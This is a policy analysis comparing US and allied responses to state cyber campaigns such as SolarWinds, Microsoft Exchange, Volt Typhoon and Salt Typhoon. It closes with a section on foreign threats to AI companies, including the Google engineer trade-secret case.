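Companies also have to check which version of the war exclusion their policy contains. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists dozens of variants from insurers and brokers such as AIG, Beazley, Chubb and Zurich. Several have no rule for deciding which state was responsible for an attack. Others exclude operations that seriously harm a state unless the insured company is the only victim, which would help a company singled out by a foreign state. Simmons & Simmons found in March 2026 that many policies outside Lloyd's still used wording close to a clause that predates the Second World War.

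Courts have barely tested the new clauses. In August 2026, after the United States charged 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards over intrusions at companies, Rosanes (2026) wrote in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that cyber policies should probably cover such intrusions. Rosanes expected slow attribution and differences between the exclusions in a company's various policies to hold up claims.

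## Why did some spying campaigns bring sanctions and others only a statement?

NotPetya ruined companies' computers and cost them billions of dollars. Three years later, Russian hackers tampered with software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, so they could read other people's files. They destroyed nothing, but the United States still imposed sanctions on Russia about four months after the campaign came to light. In early 2021, Chinese hackers broke into tens of thousands of computers through Microsoft's email software. The United States organised an unusually broad international condemnation but imposed no sanctions.

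### A tampered update

Orion is a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the hackers inserted their code during the build, the automated step that turns source code into a finished product. The source code itself was unchanged, so a programmer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The hackers tested this method in October 2019, after at least nine months inside the company's systems, and then hid a backdoor in versions of Orion released between March and June 2020. Customers installed the backdoor themselves as part of a routine update from a supplier they trusted.

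Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version of SolarWinds' software. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers. SolarWinds estimates that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. The company had an interest in a low estimate, but in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021), four US agencies also reported that only a small share of the 18,000 had been targeted further. The agencies called the campaign "an intelligence gathering effort". Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

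The SolarWinds hackers gave up most of the access they had gained by sending a "kill switch" to 99% of their potential victims, which permanently disabled the backdoor there (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021, *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?*). They probably did this to stay hidden, since every extra network they used was another chance of being caught. By some estimates, they kept their access to the networks they wanted for nearly nine months.

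### The response of April 2021

On 15 April 2021 President Biden formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and signed Executive Order 14024, a sanctions order aimed at Russia's "harmful foreign activities". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists the main measures: limits on lending to the Russian state, sanctions on six technology companies and the expulsion of ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington.

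The lending limits stopped American financial institutions from buying new bonds from Russia's central bank, finance ministry or national wealth fund. Earlier sanctions had covered only non-rouble bonds, and more than 80% of Russian government debt was in roubles. But American investors could still buy existing bonds from one another, and the ban took effect two months later to give markets time to adjust. Officials wanted to raise Russia's borrowing costs without causing trouble elsewhere.

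The six companies were less closely linked to the SolarWinds hack than the publicity suggested, and the Treasury Department did not claim that any of them had worked on it. In *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021), the department accused Pasit and SVA of doing research for the SVR's hacking operations. Neobit and AST had allegedly worked for the SVR and two other Russian services. Positive Technologies, a security company, allegedly ran conventions where spies recruited, and ERA Technopolis housed units of the GRU, which was not accused of the SolarWinds hack. Under the new order, the Treasury only had to find that the companies operated in Russia's technology sector, much as it had sanctioned North Korean officials in 2015 for the jobs they held.

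Officials tied the package to Russian interference in the 2020 election as well as to SolarWinds, and nobody outside the government can say how much of it Biden would have approved for the hack alone. Officials also said that parts of the response would "remain unseen".

The allies mostly responded with statements. NATO members declared solidarity, and the European Union and Australia supported the attribution. Britain, France, Denmark and Estonia agreed to help plan an American military cyber exercise. FCW's *White House sanctions Russia over SolarWinds campaign, election interference* (2021) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman called the sanctions illegal and promised to reciprocate.

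### Was it more than ordinary spying?

A reporter asked officials why SolarWinds deserved such a response when the United States and its allies also spy by computer. One official gave three reasons, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). First, the compromise was very broad. Second, a hacker can switch from spying to disruption "at the blink of an eye", too fast for defenders to react, and Russia had a reckless record. Third, private companies bore most of the cost of cleaning up.

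The White House said the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, but the hackers exploited very few of them and cut off their own access to most of the rest. Companies still faced real costs, because every customer that had installed the tampered update had to check its network, whether or not anyone had used the backdoor.

The risk of disruption is a better argument. NotPetya had also spread through an infected software update, which a Russian service used to wipe victims' computers. A company that found the SolarWinds backdoor in 2020 couldn't know whether the hackers meant to spy or to destroy. Still, the NotPetya hackers worked for the GRU, while the SVR, the agency behind SolarWinds, had a long record of quiet spying. The SVR had got into unclassified email at the White House and the State Department in 2014 and 2015, and the Obama administration treated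 that as traditional espionage and did not retaliate.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argues in The Dispatch's *Self-Delusion on the Russia Hack* that the United States had "no principled basis to complain" about the Russian hack because it breaks into foreign governments' networks every day and on a huge scale. He was replying partly to politicians such as Senator Richard Durbin, who had called the hack virtually a declaration of war. Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist quoted in Fortune (2021), thought that America's own spying would break any rule that justified retaliation.

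Alperovitch and Ward cite a close American precedent for the SolarWinds campaign. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines. For decades American spies weakened the machines and read the customers' messages. That operation also abused customers' trust in a supplier, but Crypto AG sold mainly to foreign governments and armed forces, while SolarWinds sold to thousands of ordinary businesses.

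The objection is a convincing reason not to call SolarWinds an attack, but it doesn't rule out a response by the United States. Countries that spy on each other also arrest each other's spies and expel each other's diplomats. Alperovitch and Ward think such measures were appropriate for SolarWinds. They think anything harsher could backfire, because a state that gets the same punishment for careful and careless spying has no reason to be careful. By that standard, the expulsions were normal, and the bond ban went further than spying usually warrants.

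### Microsoft Exchange

Microsoft Exchange is software that organisations use to run their own email servers. Hackers working with the MSS, China's civilian intelligence ministry, found flaws in it that Microsoft did not yet know about. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, explained in 2022 that the flaws let an outsider connect to a server as if authorised, gain greater privileges and install a "web shell", a small script for controlling the server remotely. Installing Microsoft's fix does not remove the web shell.

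The campaign probably began as limited spying. Alperovitch and Ward believe that in late February 2021 the hackers learned a fix was coming and decided to get into as many servers as they could before it arrived. They scanned practically the whole internet for vulnerable servers and broke into those they found. Many of the web shells lacked strong passwords, so criminals could use them too. Alperovitch and Ward feared a wave of ransomware attacks that could cripple small and medium-sized organisations.

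The White House later put the damage at tens of thousands of computers and networks. About 13,000 of the victims were American organisations, according to Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* (2026). Canada said several thousand Canadian organisations had been at risk, and three ministers called the hacking "unprecedented and indiscriminate" in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on China’s cyber campaigns* (2021).

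American officials began by helping the victims. Hundreds of US servers still contained web shells at the end of March, and in April the Justice Department announced that it had a court's permission to remove them. The FBI deleted the web shells from privately owned computers but left any other malware for the owners to find. The National Security Agency also told Microsoft about further flaws in Exchange that it could have kept for its own spying. These victims received more practical help than Sony had, although Sony had suffered far more damage.

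### What the July 2021 statement did

On 19 July 2021 the United States blamed, with high confidence, hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The European Union, NATO, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan joined in, though *U.S. Leads Coalition Accusing China of Hacking* (Lemert and Runde, 2021) notes that some were more forceful than others. The EU said that the hacking had come from Chinese territory and urged China to act against it, which is milder than accusing China's government of doing it. NATO only acknowledged its members' statements.

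When it blamed China for the Exchange hack, the United States imposed no sanctions. The common belief that it did may come from the criminal charges that the Justice Department published the same day against four MSS hackers. Those charges concerned a different campaign, against organisations in at least a dozen countries, in which the hackers allegedly sought research on an Ebola vaccine. *The White House Responded to the Chinese Hacks* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021) confirms that there were no sanctions and that the charges were unrelated to Exchange. *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (White House, 2021) records that the government publicly attributed the Exchange hack, complained to senior Chinese officials and gave defenders technical advice.

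Charges over the Exchange hack came much later, in the case against Xu Zewei, an alleged MSS contractor. Prosecutors published the indictment, which also names a second Chinese man, Zhang Yu, after Xu's arrest in July 2025. Italy extradited Xu in April 2026. He pleaded not guilty in Houston (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*) and says the police have the wrong man.

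The reasons officials gave for punishing Russia in April applied at least as well to China in July. The Exchange hack affected more organisations than the Russian campaign. The hackers also left web shells open, which let in criminals whom nobody controlled and made disruption more likely. The White House repeated its complaint about costs to "mostly private sector victims". Alperovitch and Ward called the difference in response "a major strategic inconsistency".

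Biden explained that investigators were "still determining exactly what happened", The Dispatch reported. He also said he understood that the Chinese government was protecting the hackers, not doing the hacking itself. That was hard to reconcile with his officials' high confidence about the MSS's role, although the ministry's use of contractors blurs the distinction. An official said further action remained possible.

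The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s response to China hack seen as tepid* (2021) reported that critics in Washington thought economic ties with Beijing had held Biden back. No official gave this as the reason, but it would also explain the caution of the allies, many of which trade more with China than with the United States. Sanctions might have broken up the coalition Biden had just assembled. Adam Segal, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a reporter in an article carried by the Henry Herald that he doubted the coalition was worth much without sanctions, because a stern warning would not change China's behaviour.

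### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon was closer to SolarWinds than to Exchange. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that Chinese hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about wiretaps that American courts had ordered. China could have used the wiretap data to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The following month, a White House official said the hackers had breached at least nine American companies.

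This is a very clear case of spying for security. The Treasury nevertheless sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a Chinese company, on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, accusing it of direct involvement. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan as well as America's usual intelligence partners, published a joint technical advisory. It named Sichuan Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies as suppliers to China's intelligence services.

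Volt Typhoon's hackers stole comparatively little. In February 2024, US agencies issued an advisory with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand describing intrusions at American communications, energy, transport and water operators. Some of the intrusions had begun at least five years earlier. The hackers used the administrative tools already on each network, which made them hard to detect. The agencies concluded that such targets had little value for spying and that China was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. A week before the advisory, the Justice Department had announced another court-approved clean-up, this time of hundreds of home and small-office routers that the hackers used to disguise their traffic.

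None of the sanctions that the Treasury announced against Chinese hackers in 2024 and early 2025 were for Volt Typhoon. Strangely, the campaign most likely to end in physical harm drew a milder public response than the theft of phone records. One possible reason is that the United States had not publicly identified any company or individual behind it, and the Treasury needs a named target to sanction. Another is that the United States does something similar. Goldsmith cites a *New York Times* report that the United States placed "potentially crippling malware" in Russia's electricity grid as a warning.

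American officials raised Volt Typhoon with China in private. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a Geneva meeting in December 2024 had made remarks that the Americans took as an indirect admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan. If that reading is right, China was using its access as a threat, and sanctions on one or two contractors would probably not have persuaded it to give up that access.

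### Sanctions on Chinese contractors

Alperovitch and Ward complained in 2021 that successive US presidents had refused to sanction China for hacking, although the European Union had imposed such sanctions. The United States began to do the same in 2024.

| Date | Whom the Treasury sanctioned | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A Wuhan technology company and two men | Acting as a front for MSS hackers who targeted US critical infrastructure |
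| December 2024 | Sichuan Silence, a security company, and an employee | Breaking into about 81,000 firewalls worldwide in 2020 |
| 3 January 2025 | Integrity Technology Group | Supplying infrastructure to Flax Typhoon |
| 17 January 2025 | Sichuan Juxinhe; Yin Kecheng, a hacker | Salt Typhoon; a breach of the Treasury itself |
| March 2025 | Zhou Shuai, a data broker, and his company | Selling stolen data and access to hacked networks |

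Britain joined the first of these actions, accusing the same group of targeting members of its parliament. The sanctions fall mostly on small companies that sell their services to Chinese agencies. They can scare away those companies' foreign customers and partners but don't affect ordinary trade between the United States and China. By contrast, the United States sanctioned the GRU and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, in 2016, and had already sanctioned North Korea's main intelligence agency over the attack on Sony.

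The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that the second Trump administration had halted a plan to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon to avoid endangering a trade truce with China. Trump and Xi had agreed the truce in October, after China had shown that year that it could hurt American manufacturers by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The report relies on unnamed officials, but it fits the timing, since every measure in the table came before the truce. It concerns one decision in late 2025, so it does not show that trade concerns prevented every possible measure in 2026.

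Prosecutions continued, though. Italian police arrested Xu between two rounds of trade talks, and his extradition went ahead during the truce. Prosecutions are easier to keep separate from diplomacy than sanctions are, because a court has already approved the charges and a foreign police force decides when to make the arrest. Dropping a case also attracts more attention than leaving a name off a sanctions list.

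America's allies imposed sanctions on Chinese contractors while Washington reportedly held back. Britain sanctioned Integrity Technology Group and another Chinese contractor, i-Soon, in December 2025, within a week of the *Financial Times* report. The sanctions the European Union imposed in March 2026 also covered companies based in China. These measures were no harsher than the Treasury's earlier ones.

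### American policy since 2025

The legal powers remain in place after the change of president, and the Treasury was still using the cyber sanctions order in November 2026. Friedman concludes that the combination of sanctions, charges and diplomacy remains intact, but that the institutions behind it have weakened. He cites the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to advise on cyber strategy and which in 2025 found the first measurable decline in the government's cyber capacity since 2019.

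In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of an expert board that was investigating the Salt Typhoon campaign. That same month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telecommunications companies were legally required to secure their networks against such intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling in November. These decisions left the companies with more of the responsibility for deciding how to keep Chinese spies out, at a time when the government was also reluctant to punish China.

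The administration has emphasised offensive operations more. Its August 2026 programme for private contractors is aimed at criminals, but the armed forces have broader authority. A 2018 law lets them take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against continuing campaigns by Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, if the top of the chain of command approves. Siebens and Pytlak note that a draft defence bill for 2026 directed the Pentagon to devise a credible strategy for deterring cyberattacks, especially on infrastructure that the military depends on. Several of Volt Typhoon's targets fit that description. If the military has disrupted the group's operations, the government may have good reason not to announce it, so the absence of sanctions doesn't prove that the government did nothing.

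### Comparing the four campaigns

| | SolarWinds | Microsoft Exchange | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Up to 18,000 downloads; fewer than 100 customers hacked | Tens of thousands of computers and networks | Operators in several infrastructure sectors | At least nine US telecoms companies, and others abroad |
| Recklessness | Low; hackers shut most of their own backdoors | High; web shells left open to criminals | Careful intrusion, but for possible sabotage | Low |
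| Main target | Government agencies and selected companies | Anyone with a vulnerable server | Civilian infrastructure | Officials' and politicians' communications |
| Accused state | Russia | China | China | China |
| Economic cost of a strong response | Low | High | High | High |
| Main public response | Bond limits, six companies sanctioned, ten expulsions | Joint statement; charges unsealed in 2025 | Joint advisory; router clean-up | One company sanctioned; joint advisory |

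The Exchange hack was the largest and most careless of the four campaigns, but nobody faced sanctions over it when the allies condemned it, so neither scale nor recklessness explains who did. The two campaigns that brought sanctions were both careful operations against the US government or the people who run it. That may be a coincidence, but officials have a personal interest in stopping a foreign service from reading their messages, and small businesses with hacked email servers have less influence in Washington.

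It is hard to separate the effect of which state was accused from the effect of economic cost, because three of the campaigns were Chinese and a strong response to China is always expensive. Russia's bond market mattered little to Americans, but Biden's officials still took care to limit the side effects. The response to Salt Typhoon suggests that cost affects whom a government punishes more than whether it responds. Biden's Treasury sanctioned one contractor in Sichuan at almost no cost to American business, and did so in its last week, when its successors would have to deal with any retaliation. Sanctions on the ministry that employed the contractor would have been a direct affront to Beijing, and Trump reportedly decided that they weren't worth a trade war.

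## Which threshold best explains what governments did?

American officials gave a different reason for each of their main responses. They objected to coercion after the Sony attack, to commercial theft when they charged the Chinese officers, to recklessness after NotPetya and to the breadth of the SolarWinds hack. Any of these reasons could be a general threshold only if it also explained why other hacks drew little response.

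### Six possible rules

Under each of these rules, the government would respond strongly when an operation met one condition:

- Destruction: it destroys data or equipment.
- Essential services: it hits or prepares to hit systems whose loss would seriously harm the country.
- Commercial gain: its purpose is to give the state's own companies an advantage.
- Coercion: it tries to force a political choice or suppress speech.
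- Indiscriminate scale: it hits large numbers of victims without selecting them.
- Size of loss: it costs its victims at least $1 billion.

| Case | Destruction | Essential services | Commercial gain | Coercion | Indiscriminate | $1 billion loss | Main public US response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese army thefts | No | No | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Charges |
| Las Vegas Sands | Yes | No | No | Punishment, but no known demand | No | No | Intelligence chief implicated Iran a year later |
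| Sony Pictures | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Sanctions within six weeks |
| NotPetya | Yes | Some hospitals | No | Pressure on Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Sanctions after almost nine months; later charges |
| SolarWinds | No | No | No | No | Partly | Unknown | Sanctions and expulsions |
| Microsoft Exchange | No | No | No | No | Yes | Unknown | Joint statement; later charges |
| Volt Typhoon | No | Yes | No | Possibly, over Taiwan | No | No | Advisory; router clean-up |
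| Salt Typhoon | No | Yes | No | No | No | Unknown | One contractor sanctioned |

A threshold of destruction explains the response to the Sony attack but not the response to the Las Vegas Sands attack. It also can't explain why SolarWinds led to sanctions even though the hackers destroyed nothing. Nobody can test a stricter threshold of physical damage on these eight operations, because there is no public evidence that any of them broke machinery.

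Commercial gain fits the 2014 charges against Chinese officers exactly, but it fits fewer of the later prosecutions than it first seems to. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) lists 24 American criminal cases up to May 2019, with 195 counts against 93 people, over hacking and online influence campaigns in which a foreign state had a known or likely role. Eight of the cases concerned stolen intellectual property, more than any other kind of conduct. But intellectual property can also be stolen for military use. Two of the eight cases concern the same Vermont engineering firm, from which Iranians allegedly stole missile-guidance technology for Iran's military. Commercial gain also doesn't explain the responses to Sony, NotPetya or SolarWinds, since those hackers weren't trying to help a business.

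A threshold based on essential services fits Salt Typhoon but not Volt Typhoon, which posed a greater danger to them but drew a milder public response. By 2019, prosecutors had brought few charges over attacks on critical infrastructure. Hinck and Maurer counted two, one over Iranian attacks on American banks' websites and the other over a ransomware scheme that hit hospitals and the city of Atlanta. More have followed, and the Congressional Research Service lists charges from March 2022 against Russian government employees over a campaign that targeted energy companies in 135 countries, though that campaign had ended in 2018.

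The coercion rule explains the response to the Sony attack better than any other rule. It works less well for Volt Typhoon, which may have been a warning over Taiwan, a far more serious matter than the release of a film. It also works less well for the Iranian attacks on banks from 2011 to 2013. Analysts thought Iran was retaliating for American sanctions and for a cyberattack on its uranium enrichment plants. Officials blamed Iran in the press at the time, but the government made no formal public accusation until prosecutors unsealed charges in March 2016.

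NotPetya was both indiscriminate and expensive, so it fits the last two rules. The Microsoft Exchange hack counts against the scale rule, since it compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks but brought no sanctions. The loss rule doesn't explain why the Treasury acted much faster after the Sony hack than after NotPetya, since Sony's losses were a small fraction of NotPetya's.

None of the six conditions is present in all four cases that brought sanctions (Sony, NotPetya, SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon), and eight cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters. A rule about spying on the government itself would fit SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon, but it would not fit the theft from the Office of Personnel Management, which brought no sanctions. Prosecutors came closest to charging anyone over that theft in 2017, when they charged a Chinese man, Yu Pingan, with hacking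 three companies using a rare type of malware linked to it. The charges did not mention the personnel office.

### Confidence, cost, allies and publicity

Perhaps the type of harm matters less than the political conditions at the time. A government needs to be confident about who was responsible before it responds openly, and prosecutors also need evidence against named people they can use in court. Hinck and Maurer write that prosecutors must also decide whether to accuse a state as well as its hackers, whether to keep the charges secret in the hope of an arrest, and when to publish them. In 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company, over the thefts from Siemens and Trimble. The charges did not mention the Chinese government, although researchers had linked Boyusec to the MSS. That left Beijing free to deny involvement, and Boyusec disbanded within about a month.

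Good evidence can lead a government to publicise an operation that did little harm. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four GRU men in a car outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The attempt failed, but six months later the Dutch government held a press conference and displayed copies of the men's passports and a receipt for their taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) points out that the Dutch could publish all this with little or no loss of intelligence because they had caught the men in the act. If they had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU, going public would have been much harder. But confidence doesn't determine how harsh a response will be. The United States had high confidence about who was responsible for the Exchange hack and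 imposed no sanctions for it.

What a government risks by confronting the accused state explains more of the difference. When prosecutors charged two MSS-linked hackers in December 2018, the Justice Department also wanted sanctions on several Chinese companies, according to press reports that Hinck and Maurer cite. The Treasury resisted because it thought sanctions would escalate the trade war. The *Financial Times* described a similar decision over Salt Typhoon seven years later. In both cases, the government accused China of hacking and then held back a measure that could have damaged trade talks, though both accounts rely on reporting about private discussions.

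*Strategic Publicity* (Lee 2021), a Stanford thesis, offers evidence against the political explanation. Lee compiled the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020 and found that relations with the accused state, American domestic politics and earlier accusations by private companies had no systematic effect on their timing. Lee's case studies suggest that the internal workings of the agencies involved had more influence.

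This finding is a reason not to read a diplomatic signal into every indictment. In January 2016, for example, Obama pardoned an Iranian hacker as part of diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme, and two months later prosecutors unsealed the charges over the bank attacks. But Lee studied when the government named states, and the political explanation is mainly about how the government treated those states afterwards. A list of attributions also leaves out any hack for which the government chose not to name a state. The finding is therefore compatible with the Treasury sparing Chinese companies during a trade war.

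Support from allies has not made American responses noticeably harsher. Twelve allies joined the United States in condemning China in December 2018, and a broader group did so over Exchange, but neither statement came with sanctions. The United States punished North Korea over Sony without assembling a comparable coalition. Joint accusations have nevertheless become more common. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compared 164 attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan and found growing coordination with like-minded countries. Joining a statement does an ally little harm, whereas trade sanctions would hurt its own companies.

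Few American allies use criminal charges. German authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2020 for a GRU hacker accused of breaking into their parliament's network. But Swedish prosecutors declined to charge GRU hackers because the men had been acting for the Russian government, according to *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors* (Machtiger, 2022). American prosecutors treat a hacker's work for a foreign government as a reason to publicise the case.

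Publicity may help explain why Sony drew a faster response than Sands. Victims can also apply pressure, and Hinck and Maurer attribute the indictment of Iranians for the bank attacks largely to demands from big banks for some public action. Even so, those banks, which are among the most influential companies in the country, waited years.

### What permits a response and what decides its strength

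The type of harm and the political conditions affect the government's response in different ways. To respond publicly, the government must be confident that it knows who was responsible and have a legal power that covers the case. To bring charges or impose sanctions, it also needs a person or organisation to name. The type of harm matters at this stage because it provides the legal basis and the public justification for responding. Since the sanctions order now covers almost any serious intrusion, the lack of a suitable legal power rarely prevents a response.

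How strongly the government then responds seems to depend mostly on how much it would lose by confronting the accused state, and to a lesser extent on publicity. That fits the quick sanctions on North Korea, with which the United States had little trade to lose, and the milder measures it has usually taken against China. In a 2020 dataset, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also found that the United States used sanctions and indictments differently against different countries.

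This explanation is too easy to fit to any outcome. Iran's nuclear talks can explain the silence over Sands, but the charges over the bank attacks came soon after those talks had produced a deal. Outsiders usually estimate the drawbacks of a response after seeing what the government did, so they are unlikely to find their estimates wrong.

Naming a state can also involve several decisions by different parts of a government. Lee identifies four separate channels: technical alerts, criminal charges, official statements and unofficial ones. Prosecutors decide for themselves whether to bring charges, although the White House and other departments may discuss when to unseal them. The Congressional Research Service's catalogue suggests a shift from Justice Department announcements to technical advisories. It cites a Justice Department announcement for all 16 campaigns that ended between 2016 and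 2020, but for only three of the 24 that ended between 2021 and 2025. For most of those 24, it cites technical advisories. Some of that difference will disappear as prosecutors finish their cases, and the catalogue gives only one source for each campaign. Even so, a company hacked today can expect an advisory long before an indictment, which may never come.

### The cases nobody can count

All these comparisons cover only hacks that someone discovered and disclosed. The same is true of the Council on Foreign Relations database that Machtiger cites, which lists 155 suspected state operations affecting American targets between 2005 and 2020, 71 of them Chinese. The Justice Department had brought 15 indictments, some covering several operations. The database attributes only 17 operations to the United States, a figure that Machtiger thinks is too low by orders of magnitude.

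Researchers don't agree on what to count, either. Hinck and Maurer's total is higher than Machtiger's later one, partly because they included influence campaigns and cases in which they only suspected a state was involved. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, counted 39 indictments of absent hackers since 2014 and classed only 14 as cases against state-backed hackers. A newer source, EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, covers many more countries and records attributions separately from incidents. In August 2023, Rupp and Paulus found 259 incidents in it that the victim's own government had attributed. More data like this would help researchers compare countries, but it can't include what governments and companies keep secret.

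The missing cases probably bias the conclusions. American law requires the government to name the people it sanctions or prosecutes, but not those whose servers it attacks, as Jon Bateman notes in a chapter of *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, edited by Levite, Lu and colleagues. The public record may therefore make American policy look more reliant on prosecutions and sanctions than it is, and the table would omit any covert response to Volt Typhoon.

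This problem affects the coercion rule most. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a hacker may privately reveal its identity to a victim, who can then give in without facing public pressure to retaliate. Both have reason to keep quiet. If a studio had dropped a film after a private threat, no dataset would include the case. The Sony attack may therefore be a typical case of coercion that happened to become public, and the strong response to it may be a poor guide to how such cases usually end.

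### Should governments state their thresholds?

Siebens and Pytlak, whose project Microsoft funded, want governments to say which actors and actions concern them and where their thresholds lie. A foreign agency that knows the limit is less likely to cross it by mistake, and allies that agree on a limit in advance can respond together more quickly. They also advise officials to decide what they are willing to punish, which would be useful even if the decision stayed secret. Hinck and Maurer warn that silence can also be misread, because now that criminal charges are routine, the United States may appear to accept a hack that brings none.

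One argument for keeping the threshold vague is that public commitments are risky. Egloff and Smeets argue that a public accusation can entrench hostility and limit a government's options. They recommend that governments keep their goals consistent but judge the risks of each accusation separately. A published threshold would limit a government's options further, because it would have to punish every violation or look weak. It might also have to choose between ignoring a violation and revealing how it knew who was responsible. Hackers would also know how much damage they could safely do if the threshold were precise. For example, if it were a $1 billion loss, a state could plan to cause $900 million in losses.

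That last objection applies more to thresholds based on the amount of damage than to those based on the type of conduct. The rule against commercial espionage is the clearest one the United States has stated, and it sets no minimum amount of damage. China accepted the rule in 2015, so when prosecutors charged the MSS-linked hackers in 2018, American officials could accuse China of breaking a specific commitment, and twelve allies could endorse that accusation. The rule did not settle what the punishment would be, as the argument over sanctions showed.

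Governments can also establish a rule without announcing it. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) argues that repeated accusations can gradually show which conduct states regard as unacceptable. That works only if the accusations are reasonably consistent, and American accusations over destructive attacks have not been. Someone who compared the Sands and Sony cases could conclude that the United States tolerates the wiping of a company's computers as long as the company keeps quiet.

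It therefore makes sense for governments to name the conduct they will not accept and keep some freedom over the response. They would give up little, since their response already depends on circumstances that no published rule could anticipate. However, they would have to object even when a friendly or economically important state engaged in that conduct, which may be why so few have stated their thresholds precisely.

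## What have foreign actors done to AI companies, and how have governments answered?

An AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, has the most to lose if someone steals its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. That still seemed to be true a year later, when press reports on the labs' security described stolen weights only as a danger.

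The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and neither a spy agency nor a lab with investors has much reason to announce the theft. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

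Two better-documented cases involve other kinds of secrets. A Google engineer copied designs for the company's AI supercomputers, and the United States responded with a prosecution and sanctions. US agencies also say that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American models, and the agencies have responded mainly by advising the labs.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The stolen pages described the machines that train AI models, not the models themselves. They covered Google's custom chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work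 as one supercomputer.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

Ding's job gave him access, so he did not have to break in. Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors showed that Ding had applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai and promised to help China reach international standards in computing power. They also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations. In January 2026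 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts, and the FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found "no indication" that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* called the remaining theft case "serious but ordinary". Chhabria later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts.

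The ruling makes sense as a reading of the law. A founder isn't working for the state just because he praises national policy to investors and applies for public money. If that were enough, almost anyone who stole technology to start a business in China could be guilty of espionage. Prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended or knew. They might argue that Beijing promotes its AI industry so heavily that a gain for a Chinese AI company is also a gain for the government, but that argument is about the effects of the theft.

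On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese organisations under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against foreign people and organisations involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The department did not have to prove that China's government was involved. It sanctioned Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company, and three investment partnerships linked to it. The department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

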